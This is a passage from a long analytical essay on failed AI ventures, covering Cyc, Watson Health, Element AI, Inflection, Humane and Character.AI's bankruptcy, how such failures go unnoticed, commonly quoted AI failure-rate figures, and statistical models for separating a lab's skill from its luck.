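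Although the company failed, Gwern counts the investment in its central idea, parallel computing, as a big success because it proved that people could build, program and sell machines with thousands of weak processors. Today's AI depends on thousands of processors working in parallel, though each is far more powerful than one of Hillis's.

### Cyc and the bet on one ingredient

Of these cases, Cyc most resembles the bets of today's AI labs, because its founder, Douglas Lenat, also believed that enough of one ingredient, in his case knowledge, would produce general intelligence. In the 1970s and early 1980s he had written two celebrated programs that made discoveries by following rules of thumb. One rediscovered prime numbers, and the other designed fleets that won a national tournament of a space-battle game two years running. Both made a burst of interesting discoveries and then stopped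 finding new ones. Lenat concluded that they lacked the huge stock of ordinary knowledge that people draw on for new ideas.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write out common-sense knowledge by hand in a formal language that a computer could reason with. His staff concentrated on what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it. For example, people eat only when they are awake, and halving a lump of peanut butter produces two smaller lumps, but halving a table does not produce two tables (Lenat, 1995). He expected that once Cyc had enough common sense, it would understand ordinary text, learn by reading, and eventually run its own experiments.

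Lenat believed that AI required far more knowledge but no undiscovered mechanism of thought, and that researchers who looked for an elegant theory were avoiding hard work. People who now expect intelligence to come from more compute and data could make much the same argument, but Lenat dismissed neural networks as an attempt to get a "free lunch".

Unusually for a founder, he made dated, numerical forecasts. Liu, in *Cyc*, a long and openly critical obituary for the project, collects them.

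| Forecast made | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | At least 1,000 person-years of work, probably twice that | About 2,000 person-years by 2017, with the aim unmet |
| 1990 | The pump primed by 1995 | Staff were still entering knowledge by hand |
| 1991 | Learning by reading becomes easier than hand entry at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995 | About 15 million assertions by 2015, and no such change |
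| 2001 | 100 million assertions, as many as a typical person knows, by 2007 | About 30 million by 2022 |

Lenat was about right on how much labour Cyc would take and wrong on what that labour would achieve. If Cyc had started to teach itself, the cost of adding knowledge should have collapsed. Liu estimates that it fell from about $5 an assertion before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015, which is roughly what practice and easier material might achieve without any self-teaching. In 2023 Lenat still said that people checked each new rule by hand before it went in. He said the remaining obstacle was getting Cyc to understand ordinary language, which the original plan had expected Cyc to work out for itself once it held enough knowledge.

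The company behind Cyc published little and took much of its documentation offline around 2015, so Liu had to piece the totals together from talks, news reports and old web pages. The totals are therefore best treated as approximate. Lenat's forecasts are firmer evidence because he made them in public.

People in the field disagreed about Cyc from the start. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought it was almost the only AI project worth mentioning. Students at Carnegie Mellon University named a unit of bogusness after Lenat. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc the most notorious failure in the history of AI. The same year, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to Lenat's approach, complained that outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had accomplished because nobody had published a systematic evaluation.

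Cyc did better than most as a business. Its company, Cycorp, was profitable and debt-free for decades and almost entirely owned by its employees. A 2016 MIT Technology Review article, *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, describes a commercial push that included helping doctors at the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Cyc counts as a success if the measure is survival. But a good specialised expert system could do this kind of work, and Lenat had set out to build something far more general.

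Lenat's admirers tend to value the attempt. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he admits that he never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, argues that somebody still has to get machines to reason about common sense, as Lenat tried to do. He was writing in 2023, about much weaker models than today's, and he defends the goal more than the method. Some of the expertise also spread. According to another obituary, *Doug Lenat (1950-2023)*, Lenat's colleague Guha went on to help develop RDF, a standard way of describing data on the web.

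The decision to start Cyc is easier to justify than the decision to continue it. Cyc cost about $200 million over almost 40 years, or about $5 million a year. The Chinese lab Z.ai spent slightly more than that $200 million on research compute in a single recent year. In 1984 nobody knew what a large store of common sense would do, and finding out was worth a few million dollars a year. The case for continuing was weaker after 1995, when the forecast date had passed without the predicted change. Extending the project again made sense only if there was reason to think the next ten million assertions would do what the last ten million had not, and Lenat published very little evidence that they would.

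### Watson Health and Element AI

In 2011 IBM's Watson program beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and in 2015 IBM set up Watson Health to apply the technology to medicine. It spent about $4 billion buying companies, largely for their medical data. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors, then put the project on hold in 2016 without having used it to treat patients. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to an investment firm, reportedly for a little over $1 billion. The buyer renamed the business Merative and continued its data products. IBM had plenty of data and money, but Watson's quiz win was poor evidence that the software could advise on cancer.

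Element AI's founders recognised the importance of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) years before most companies took it seriously. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's pioneers, co-founded the company in Montreal in 2016, and it raised about $257 million to bring deep learning research to ordinary businesses. It struggled to turn the research into products that many customers wanted. In late 2020 the software firm ServiceNow agreed to buy it, reportedly for $230 million, less than investors had put in. Two years later, ChatGPT brought deep learning to wide public attention.

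### The losers had the winners' traits

Profiles of today's leading labs usually credit bold leaders, heavy spending, early commitment and a belief that more hardware or data would bring success. The failures had all of these too. Lenat held to one vision for four decades despite ridicule. DARPA and IBM spent amounts few rivals could match. Hillis committed to massively parallel machines when experts thought them impractical, and Element AI committed to deep learning six years before ChatGPT. Strategic Computing and Thinking Machines relied on more hardware, Watson Health on more data and Cyc on more knowledge.

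So these traits don't guarantee success, though they may improve the odds. Today's bets are also far larger. Strategic Computing spent $1 billion over a decade, while Anthropic's filing lists $630 billion of compute contracts, so an optimist could say that the earlier programmes spent too little.

More money would probably not have rescued the expert systems, which differ most clearly from today's models in their technique. Gwern observes that neural networks keep improving as developers add compute and data, and that the extra work divides easily among many processors. Faster computers did not help expert systems in this way, because people still had to supply the rules, which grew harder to manage as they multiplied.

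Even this explanation needs care, since it comes from comparing known winners with known losers. Neural networks also disappointed people in the 1980s and 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the method, has said that computers were then thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had some technical details wrong. A lab that bet everything on neural networks in 1988 would very likely have failed despite choosing the right technique.

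### Right but too early

That imaginary lab could argue that it was right but too early. Gwern's *Timing Technology* is the best-developed version of this defence. It starts from a 1988 book about MIT's Media Lab, whose researchers foresaw much of ordinary life in the following decades, including broadband and pocket computers. Hardly any of them got rich from it. Gwern argues that people often forecast correctly what will happen but are bad at forecasting when.

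When an idea becomes practical usually depends on bottlenecks outside the inventor's control. Engineers built virtual-reality headsets for decades before the parts were good enough, and the parts became cheap only because manufacturers had made billions of smartphones. It is also hard to bet on an idea without betting on a date. Nobody can buy a share in "social networking", so a believer has to found or fund a particular company at a particular time. People therefore keep trying attractive ideas too soon and failing, until someone tries at the right time and takes the whole market, leaving everyone else too late. Pets.com collapsed, but years later investors valued Chewy, which also sells pet food online, at tens of billions of dollars.

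Experts are not much help with the date. Researchers who depend on grants have a reason not to say that their field should wait 20 years for better computers, and they rarely do. This pressure was strong in American AI because most of the federal money came from DARPA, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) records. Experts can also be sincerely wrong about what is missing. In a 1969 poll, AI researchers largely agreed that hardware was not the main obstacle to human-level AI. Gwern estimates that they had less than a millionth of the computing power they needed.

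He concludes that society should keep returning to good ideas that have failed, but less and less often. He bases this on Thompson sampling, in which a gambler facing several slot machines plays each one with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the best. The gambler plays a machine less often if it keeps failing to pay out, but never rules it out completely. An investor might retry a failed idea after 2.5 years, then after another 5, 10 and 20. Those four attempts over 37.5 years limit the losses if the idea is bad and still let the investor back it if it becomes viable.

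The argument explains a lot, but its examples suffer from survivorship bias. Online pet food, video calls and smartphones all eventually worked. Ideas that failed early and kept failing have no later success like Chewy to remind us of them, so we can't tell from these examples how often "too early" is the true explanation. One of the examples also counts against the idea that someone is always trying. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, said that anyone could have built his device in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, and that nobody was paying attention.

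The defence that a failed idea was merely early is also very hard to disprove, since any idea might succeed one day. It becomes testable when its supporters say what was missing. Suppose we think an abandoned idea is equally likely to have been bad or early, and that nothing of the kind could have worked until computers were a thousand times faster. Failures before that point are not evidence either way, because a good idea would have failed too. Suppose that afterwards a serious attempt succeeds 60% of the time if the idea was early and 5% of the time if it was bad. One failure then lowers the chance that the idea was early from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%. A second lowers it to about 15%.

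By this test, expert systems were a bad route to general intelligence. Their supporters had blamed a lack of computing power, but the systems stayed narrow even after computers became much more powerful. Neural networks were also short of computing power and improved greatly once they had more, so their early backers can reasonably claim to have been right too soon. Lisp machines were, if anything, too late, because cheaper general-purpose computers were about to overtake them.

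A programme can pursue a goal ahead of its time but use the wrong method. DARPA's robot vehicle led indirectly to today's driverless taxis, through a series of races the agency sponsored in the 2000s, but the taxis use neural networks for vision rather than the hand-built programs of the 1980s. Thinking Machines has a stronger claim to having been early, because massively parallel computing was both its goal and its method, and later developers found that it suited neural networks.

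Cyc has done badly so far. Lenat predicted that learning would take off at about ten million facts, but Cyc passed that number and it didn't. A supporter can answer that Cyc never reached his later figure of 100 million, or that the real obstacle was language. In his last paper, written with Marcus, Lenat hoped that neural networks could translate English into Cyc's formal language. A lab could now test this by comparing a current model with and without access to Cyc's knowledge. If the knowledge made the model much more reliable, part of Lenat's bet would seem premature rather than wrong. But his defenders would have to agree in advance that a poor result counts against him, because otherwise they could always name another missing piece.

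If the defence is correct and nobody can predict the right moment to start, then luck partly explains both the failure of those who started too soon and the success of those who started at the right moment. We should therefore think better of the early founders' judgement than their results suggest, and treat good timing as weak evidence of unusual foresight.

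## How failed AI bets drop out of view today

Element AI was sold for less than its investors had put in, and most failed AI companies seem to end similarly. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese analysis of 914 AI companies from the past 70 years, finds that other firms absorbed between 60% and 80% of those that failed, and that this share has held steady for four decades. The analysts looked for companies that had mattered in each wave of AI, so they probably missed many small ones that closed. Even so, the finding helps explain why failures are hard to see. A bankruptcy leaves court records, whereas an absorbed company may leave only a press release about joining a larger team. Investors also often call such a sale an "exit", the same word they use for very profitable sales.

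### Hiring deals, asset sales and merged products

In a hiring deal, a larger firm hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to train its own models and offer a personal assistant called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff, in a deal that Tech Monitor puts at $650 million. Inflection stayed in business under new managers and turned to selling AI to other companies, so there was no bankruptcy or takeover to report. But it had stopped doing what it had raised the money to do, which is a better test of whether a strategic bet failed than whether the company still exists.

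Three months later, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, another start-up that trained its own models. Cai (2024) reported in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* that regulators were soon looking into both deals. The regulators were worried about competition, but the deals also make it harder to count failures.

Humane's failure was easier to see. The company made hardware and was not an AI lab. It raised more than $240 million for the AI Pin, a wearable device that ran other companies' models. *The downfall of AI startup Humane* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that many reviewers found the pin did not work, and that for months customers returned more pins each day than they bought. Nine months after the first deliveries, HP bought Humane's assets and turned the team into an "innovation lab" called HP IQ. The pins stopped working at the end of that month. HP gave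 the price as $116 million (Lazzaro has $166 million, probably a slip). At either price, the investors as a group lost money. If Humane had sold itself a year earlier, before anyone could review the pin, outsiders would have known only that HP had bought a promising team.

Large companies can also close a product or merge it into another one. OpenAI's video app, Sora, topped Apple's US download chart in September 2025 and was gone seven months later, according to DoNews' *AI这一年，倒下的APP们* (2026). Сизов's *Кладовище проектів штучного інтелекту поступово збільшується* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, attributes the closure to high running costs and trouble keeping users. OpenAI withdrew its web browser, Atlas, on 9 August 2026, less than a year after launch, and moved the most useful features into ChatGPT. It did the same with Operator, an agent that could use websites on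 a person's behalf.

These three endings mean different things. Sora looks like a commercial failure. Operator is hard to call one, because OpenAI kept the capability and gave it to far more people. Some of Atlas's features were evidently worth keeping, but the bet on a separate browser failed. Outsiders can't track how the features OpenAI kept are doing, because a feature inside ChatGPT has no download figures or revenue of its own. A count of failed companies would miss all three closures, since OpenAI itself survived them.

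### Character.AI

Character.AI went through a hiring deal, a long search for a buyer, a bankruptcy and an auction, and would have looked like a success at some of these stages and a failure at others. Its better-known founder, Noam Shazeer, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Quartz, he left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had developed. That November, he and Daniel De Freitas, also from Google, started Character.AI, which trained its own models and let people chat with invented characters. In March 2023, investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz invested $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had no revenue at the time.

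Its lead did not last. Before the founders left, Huang, a reporter at The Information, wrote that bigger rivals had begun to encroach on the company's market. On 2 August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders. They took 30 of about 130 employees with them, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, and the company decided to stop building its own models and use free ones such as Meta's Llama. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times their value 17 months earlier. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, and people inside Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that getting Shazeer back was the largest factor in the price. The remaining employees received ownership of the company, according to Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report.

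Two months later Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with the company's chatbots, and she argued that the platform had caused his death. Other families brought similar cases. Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026) describes finding many chatbots devoted to suicide on a service the company called safe for children 13 and over. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025. In early 2026, it and Google agreed to settle several of the lawsuits.

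Meanwhile, in 2025, Character.AI executives discussed selling the company or raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion, according to Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*. Starting that August, a bank approached about 28 possible buyers and investors and got one offer, which was unusable. Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026) takes these details from a sworn declaration by the company's later banker, who wrote that the "litigation and regulatory overhang" had put people off. He was trying to persuade a court that a short auction would be enough, so he had a reason to stress how thoroughly the company had already searched.

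The accounts suggest that lawsuits were only part of the trouble. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) gives the revenue and losses from the chief executive's declaration to the court. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the costs, which the news site 404 Media took from the same declaration.

| Item | Per month |
|---|---|
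| Subscriptions (August 2026) | $2.8 million |
| Advertising (August 2026) | $2.5 million |
| Compute (average, January to August 2026) | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits (same average) | $2.5 million |
| Operating loss (August 2026) | $8–9 million |

The company reported 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on the service. It therefore earned about 44 cents a month from each user and spent about 58 cents on compute, not counting salaries and legal fees. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself called the business unsustainable even without its legal problems. His headline is much broader than one company's accounts can support. The gap between revenue and compute spending was also closing, because compute had fallen from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025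 while revenue was rising. With patient investors the company might have broken even eventually, but the lawsuits made them very hard to find.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Disney, which had ordered the company to stop using its characters the year before, offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Disney also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026).

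The rest went to auction in December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Together with Disney's payment, that comes to about 5% of the 2023 valuation.

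Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that a judge made the company reveal who was behind the bidder, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale, saying that 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts belonged to minors. The company says it will not transfer any under-18 accounts. A court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

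An observer who judged the start-up in August 2024 would have recorded a return of two and a half times the investors' money, while one who waited until October 2026 would have recorded a bankruptcy. The fairest record would probably have two entries, because the company made two strategic bets. The first was that a young company could train its own models and build a consumer business on them. That bet ended in August 2024, when the founders left and the company gave up its models, and an observer could have recorded the failure that week. The second was that a chatbot app running on other people's models could pay for itself. Outsiders would have recorded that failure about a year late, because only insiders knew how badly the search for a buyer was going.

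Character.AI was never a failure for everyone. The early investors did very well, and the founders presumably did too. Google got Shazeer back, but he has since left for OpenAI, so it is less clear that the deal was worth what Google paid. The employees who stayed received shares that may now be worth little or nothing. The families who sued had taken no part in the bet and were harmed the most. Judged by the public good, Character.AI was failing well before August 2024, while it was valued at $1 billion.

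### Models that labs never release

A lab that abandons a training run doesn't have to tell anyone, whereas a bankrupt company at least has to explain itself to a court. In late 2024 three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor saw no reason to doubt that labs had carried out larger training runs and kept the results to themselves, but thought it much less clear what to conclude from this.

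The runs might have failed for technical reasons, or produced models that didn't improve on the old ones enough to be worth releasing, or the developers might still have been working on them. A lab may also keep a large model because it is too expensive to sell but useful for training cheaper ones, which would be a success that customers never see. Some unreleased models also come out later, as when OpenAI released one of the models in those reports as GPT-4.5.

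An unreleased model is some evidence of failure, but how much depends on how often labs hold back good models. Suppose 30 of every 100 large training runs disappoint, and labs withhold 60% of the disappointing models and 20% of the good ones. They then withhold 18 disappointing models and 14 good ones, so 56% of the withheld models are disappointing. That is well above the overall rate of 30%, but an outsider who assumed that every withheld model had failed would be wrong nearly half the time. Only 12 of the 68 released models, or 18%, are disappointing, so anyone who judged large training runs by the released models would underestimate how often they disappoint.

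Labs' own statements don't settle which bets failed. Narayanan and his co-authors observe that once one company admits to a problem, it becomes much easier for others to do so. News of failed runs is therefore likely to come in bursts, and a year without such news doesn't mean the runs went well. They also point out that Ilya Sutskever had reason to talk up scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and to play it down once he ran a start-up with far less money. Meta's largest Llama 4 model is unusual because the company announced it before shelving it.

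### What final training runs leave out

Denain and Wu come closest to measuring how much of a lab's work outsiders never see. They estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's total spending on research compute, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's.

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their stock-market filings. Hardly anyone publishes the cost of a final run, so Denain and Wu worked it out from the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

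cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds into hours. They assumed a utilisation of roughly 15% to 35% for the main stage of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They ran 50,000 simulations with values drawn mostly from those ranges. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because labs pay for a model's research some months before releasing it.

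The cost estimates have wide margins of error. The same run costs 4.7 times as much at the expensive end of both ranges as at the cheap end. For reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the assumed utilisation is 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would at least double the estimated cost of that stage.

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. The top of that range would be 36% of MiniMax's spending on research compute. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. MiniMax may therefore not differ from the others. Denain and Wu wondered whether companies behind the leaders can skip some experiments, but they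 accept that three companies are too few to tell.

The totals are uncertain as well. OpenAI's comes from documents that journalists saw in September 2024, which included a forecast for the year's last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion in all. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs 8%. Z.ai's total leaves out the company's own hardware, so the true share of final runs may be lower than 12.3%. All three figures also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computing because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

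The remainder also pays for synthetic data and useful experiments, so it is not all failure. A $1 million test that stops a lab from wasting $50 million on a final run is money well spent, even though the idea it tested failed. Some of the remainder also went to large models that disappointed, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

Only companies that get far enough to sell shares to the public have to produce stock-market filings, so these filings also have a survivorship problem. Bankruptcy papers cover companies that failed, and they are how we know what Character.AI spent on compute. A start-up that ends in a hiring deal may never file either kind of document, so the labs that tried to build leading models and gave up are among those we know least about. Denain and Wu hoped for better data when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic went public, and SpaceX and Anthropic have now done so.

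### The failure rates people quote

Since nobody has counted AI labs' failed bets, people often quote a failure rate for something else. The most widely repeated figure is 42%. Begeek's French article *L'IA a déjà son cimetière, et même les géants s'y brûlent* (2026) reported that companies abandon about 42% of AI initiatives, citing S&P Global Market Intelligence. A month earlier, InternetUA's Ukrainian article *ШІ-стартапи та проєкти закриваються. Які продукти не змогли втриматися на ринку* (2026) gave the same figure but credited TechCrunch. By November, Сизов had published a translation that, read literally, describes the initiatives as "remaining their parent corporations".

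S&P counted companies instead. In its 2025 survey, 42% said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year before. We can't turn that into a share of initiatives. Even if every company had the same number, the share abandoned could be anywhere from about 21% (if those companies dropped just over half of theirs and the others dropped none) to 71% (if those companies dropped all of theirs and the others dropped half). In any case, the survey covered businesses that were trying to use AI, and a bank, for example, can drop a chatbot it was testing without having bet much on it.

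A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, says that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, about twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND did not measure the failure rate itself. Its researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, which is a reasonable way to learn about causes but can't produce a rate.

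The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which MIT's NANDA project published in 2025. It drew on interviews with 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from business leaders and a review of about 300 public AI projects. Only 5% of the customised AI tools in the study got past a trial and produced a measurable financial benefit. A tool that saved employees time without visibly raising profits would count among the 95%. These were customers' projects, and the lab that supplied the model may still earn revenue from a failed trial.

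Lists of dead AI tools mix several kinds of ending. Boing Boing's *AI Graveyard* describes one list of 142 tools, of which 19 (13%) had announced that they were closing, 62 had been acquired, and 61 had websites that no longer worked. Only the first group had clearly closed. Some of the acquired tools are still running, and their founders may be happy with the sale.

Another list had reached 1,895 tools by 20 November 2026, but DoNews warns that it includes renamed and merged products, so it isn't a count of failed companies. It is 13 times as long as the first list, probably mainly because its compilers searched harder or used looser criteria. Neither list includes the number of tools launched, so neither gives a failure rate. Also, most of the tools were small applications, often built on other companies' models, and their makers never faced the choices that a lab faces.

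Huxiu's analysts came closer to what we need by starting from what companies said beforehand. They collected 239 public promises about AI that named a target year, and found that companies had kept only about 10% of them on time. For self-driving cars, companies kept 6 out of 95 on time. But a promise fulfilled a year late counts as broken, and companies make such promises partly to raise money, so the figure mostly measures how reliable their timetables are.

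To measure the labs' bets, someone would have to start with a list of labs, such as every company that had raised at least $100 million by the end of 2023 to train its own language models. They would then have to find out what became of each one, using a definition of failure chosen in advance. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI would all be on the list, and all three lost their chief executives to larger firms by the end of August 2024.

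## How much a success says about judgement and how much about luck

A complete list of labs and their fates would show how often each kind of strategic bet succeeded. But we couldn't tell from it whether the people behind a particular success judged well or got lucky, because both would be listed as successes. Statisticians have a standard way of dividing the credit between judgement and luck.

### Skill plus noise

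Suppose that a lab's result is its skill plus some noise. Skill here means anything lasting about the lab that helps its results, including good judgement and the ability to carry out a plan. Noise is everything else, which is mostly luck. If both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the best estimate of a lab's skill is

expected skill = average + [skill variance / (skill variance + noise variance)] × (result − average)

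Variance is the square of the spread (standard deviation), which measures how far a typical lab is from the average. The fraction in square brackets is the share of the variance in labs' results that comes from skill. If luck plays no part, the fraction is 1 and each lab's result measures its skill exactly. If luck explains almost all the variance, the fraction is close to 0 and every lab's expected skill is close to the average, whatever its result.

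Bold strategies have more varied results, so a bold lab's result is a noisier measure of its skill. For example, two labs might come from a field where average skill is 0 and the spread of skill is 1.

| | Cautious lab | Bold lab |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of noise | 1 | 3 |
| Result | 2 | 6 |
| Fraction credited to skill | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 | 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 |
| Expected skill | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The bold lab did three times as well but is probably less skilled. Its result would have to reach 10 before we rated the two labs equally. Both estimates have wide margins, though, and there is still a 37% chance that the bold lab is more skilled. The formula also gives less weight to a bold lab's failures. A result of −6 lowers the bold lab's expected skill to only −0.6, while a result of −2 lowers a cautious lab's to −1.0.

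Nobody has measured the spread of noise for AI labs, so we can't use the formula to score Anthropic or OpenAI. Even if we could, a lab could get a high score by carrying out a foolish plan brilliantly, so the score wouldn't prove that the lab chose its direction well.

Under a normal distribution, a better result from the same kind of lab always means higher expected skill. This can fail if luck is occasionally enormous. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated firms whose skill was equally likely to be 1 or 0. Each firm drew its luck once, on entry, and kept it for life. In every period, new firms replaced the worst 10%. With normally distributed luck, the proportion of highly skilled firms kept rising. With long-tailed luck, in which extreme values are much more common, it rose at first and then fell back towards 50%.

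We can see why by applying Bayes' theorem to their two kinds of luck.

| Firm's performance | Chance of high skill if luck is normal | Chance of high skill if luck is long-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | Practically certain | 50.5% |

If luck has a longer tail than skill, a firm that scores 100 must have been extremely lucky, and one extra point of skill would have made hardly any difference. If skill has the longer tail, the most extreme results probably come from people of extraordinary ability instead. People who disagree about whether to admire the founders of the most valuable AI lab may be disagreeing about which tail is longer.

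### Success that feeds on itself

Early luck can also help a lab for years, because a popular model earns money that the lab can spend on compute for the next one. Denrell and Liu studied this effect in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012). Their simulated players went through 50 rounds, and each had a level of skill and a level of dependence, meaning how strongly earlier results affected later ones. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, the most skilled players averaged about 40 successes, and players with more successes than that tended to be less skilled, including those who succeeded all 50 times.

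Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* gives the reason. Players of exceptional skill are rare and already win so often that momentum can't help them much. Moderately skilled players are common enough that many reach the very top through a good start and strong momentum.

A perfect record can be weaker evidence of skill than a record with some losses. Suppose skilled founders have an 80% chance of winning each of ten rounds, independently of the other rounds. Average founders have a 50% chance of winning the first round, but in their market the other nine rounds always repeat the first result. A skilled founder then has an 11% chance of a perfect record, and an average founder has a 50% chance. If the two kinds are equally common, 82% of the perfect records belong to average founders, while everyone with exactly eight wins is skilled.

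Denrell and Liu also built a version of their model with plain noise and no momentum, and found a similar pattern when the noise was strong enough. They concluded that the pattern depends on "whether extreme performance could be achieved by skill or requires luck". Their result doesn't apply to every field, and even where luck is important, the most successful may still be the most able on average.

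Evidence from real careers is mixed. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below them. But *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a reply to that study, finds that the relationship gets steeper near the top. The military test also measured only reasoning, which leaves out motivation, social skills and most of what we would call business judgement.

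Music charts offer a more direct comparison because an act's next single tests it again. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects. A record company looking for lasting talent would have done better to sign these acts, probably at a lower price.

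### The same market, eight times over

Fans of a hit can always say it won because people wanted it, and nobody can rerun history to check. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts found a way to run such a check on a small scale. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

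The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds", where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs, the same kind of visitors and no downloads at the start. If quality alone decided success, the same songs should have been the most downloaded in every world.

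The best songs, judged by their popularity in the independent group, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs also had the least predictable market shares.

*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) shows a clear difference between two runs of an experiment with different page designs. The first run showed songs in a grid in random order, and the second listed them by popularity.

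| | Random order | Sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the top song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a middling song | About 7% | About 5% |
| Inequality between songs (0 = all equal, 1 = the maximum) | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

Sorting the list also made success about 50% less predictable, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Only the page had changed, not the songs, so a larger gap between the winner and the rest was not evidence that the winner was better.

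Quality still affected how well songs did. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging cancels most of the luck, but it requires several worlds. A third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older people, produced similar inequality but a different order of songs, and the correlation with the second experiment fell to 0.52. So part of what looks like a product's quality is how well it suits the people who happen to be in the market.

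According to MIT News, Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a measure of quality that was consistent across all the worlds. They suggested that page layout might explain as much of the unpredictability as social influence does. That would change the explanation for the unpredictability more than the lesson about luck, because bands didn't control where their songs appeared on the page either.

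Businesses can test AI models on their own work before they pay, so quality should count for more than it does with free songs. But social influence affects investors as well as customers, and labs need both. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers gave money to crowdfunding projects picked at random. Those projects went on to receive an average of 2.49 further donations, compared with 1.11 for the others, and the gap lasted throughout the study. An investor who backs a lab because others have already done so may be adding to a lead that began by chance.

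### Admired companies against chance

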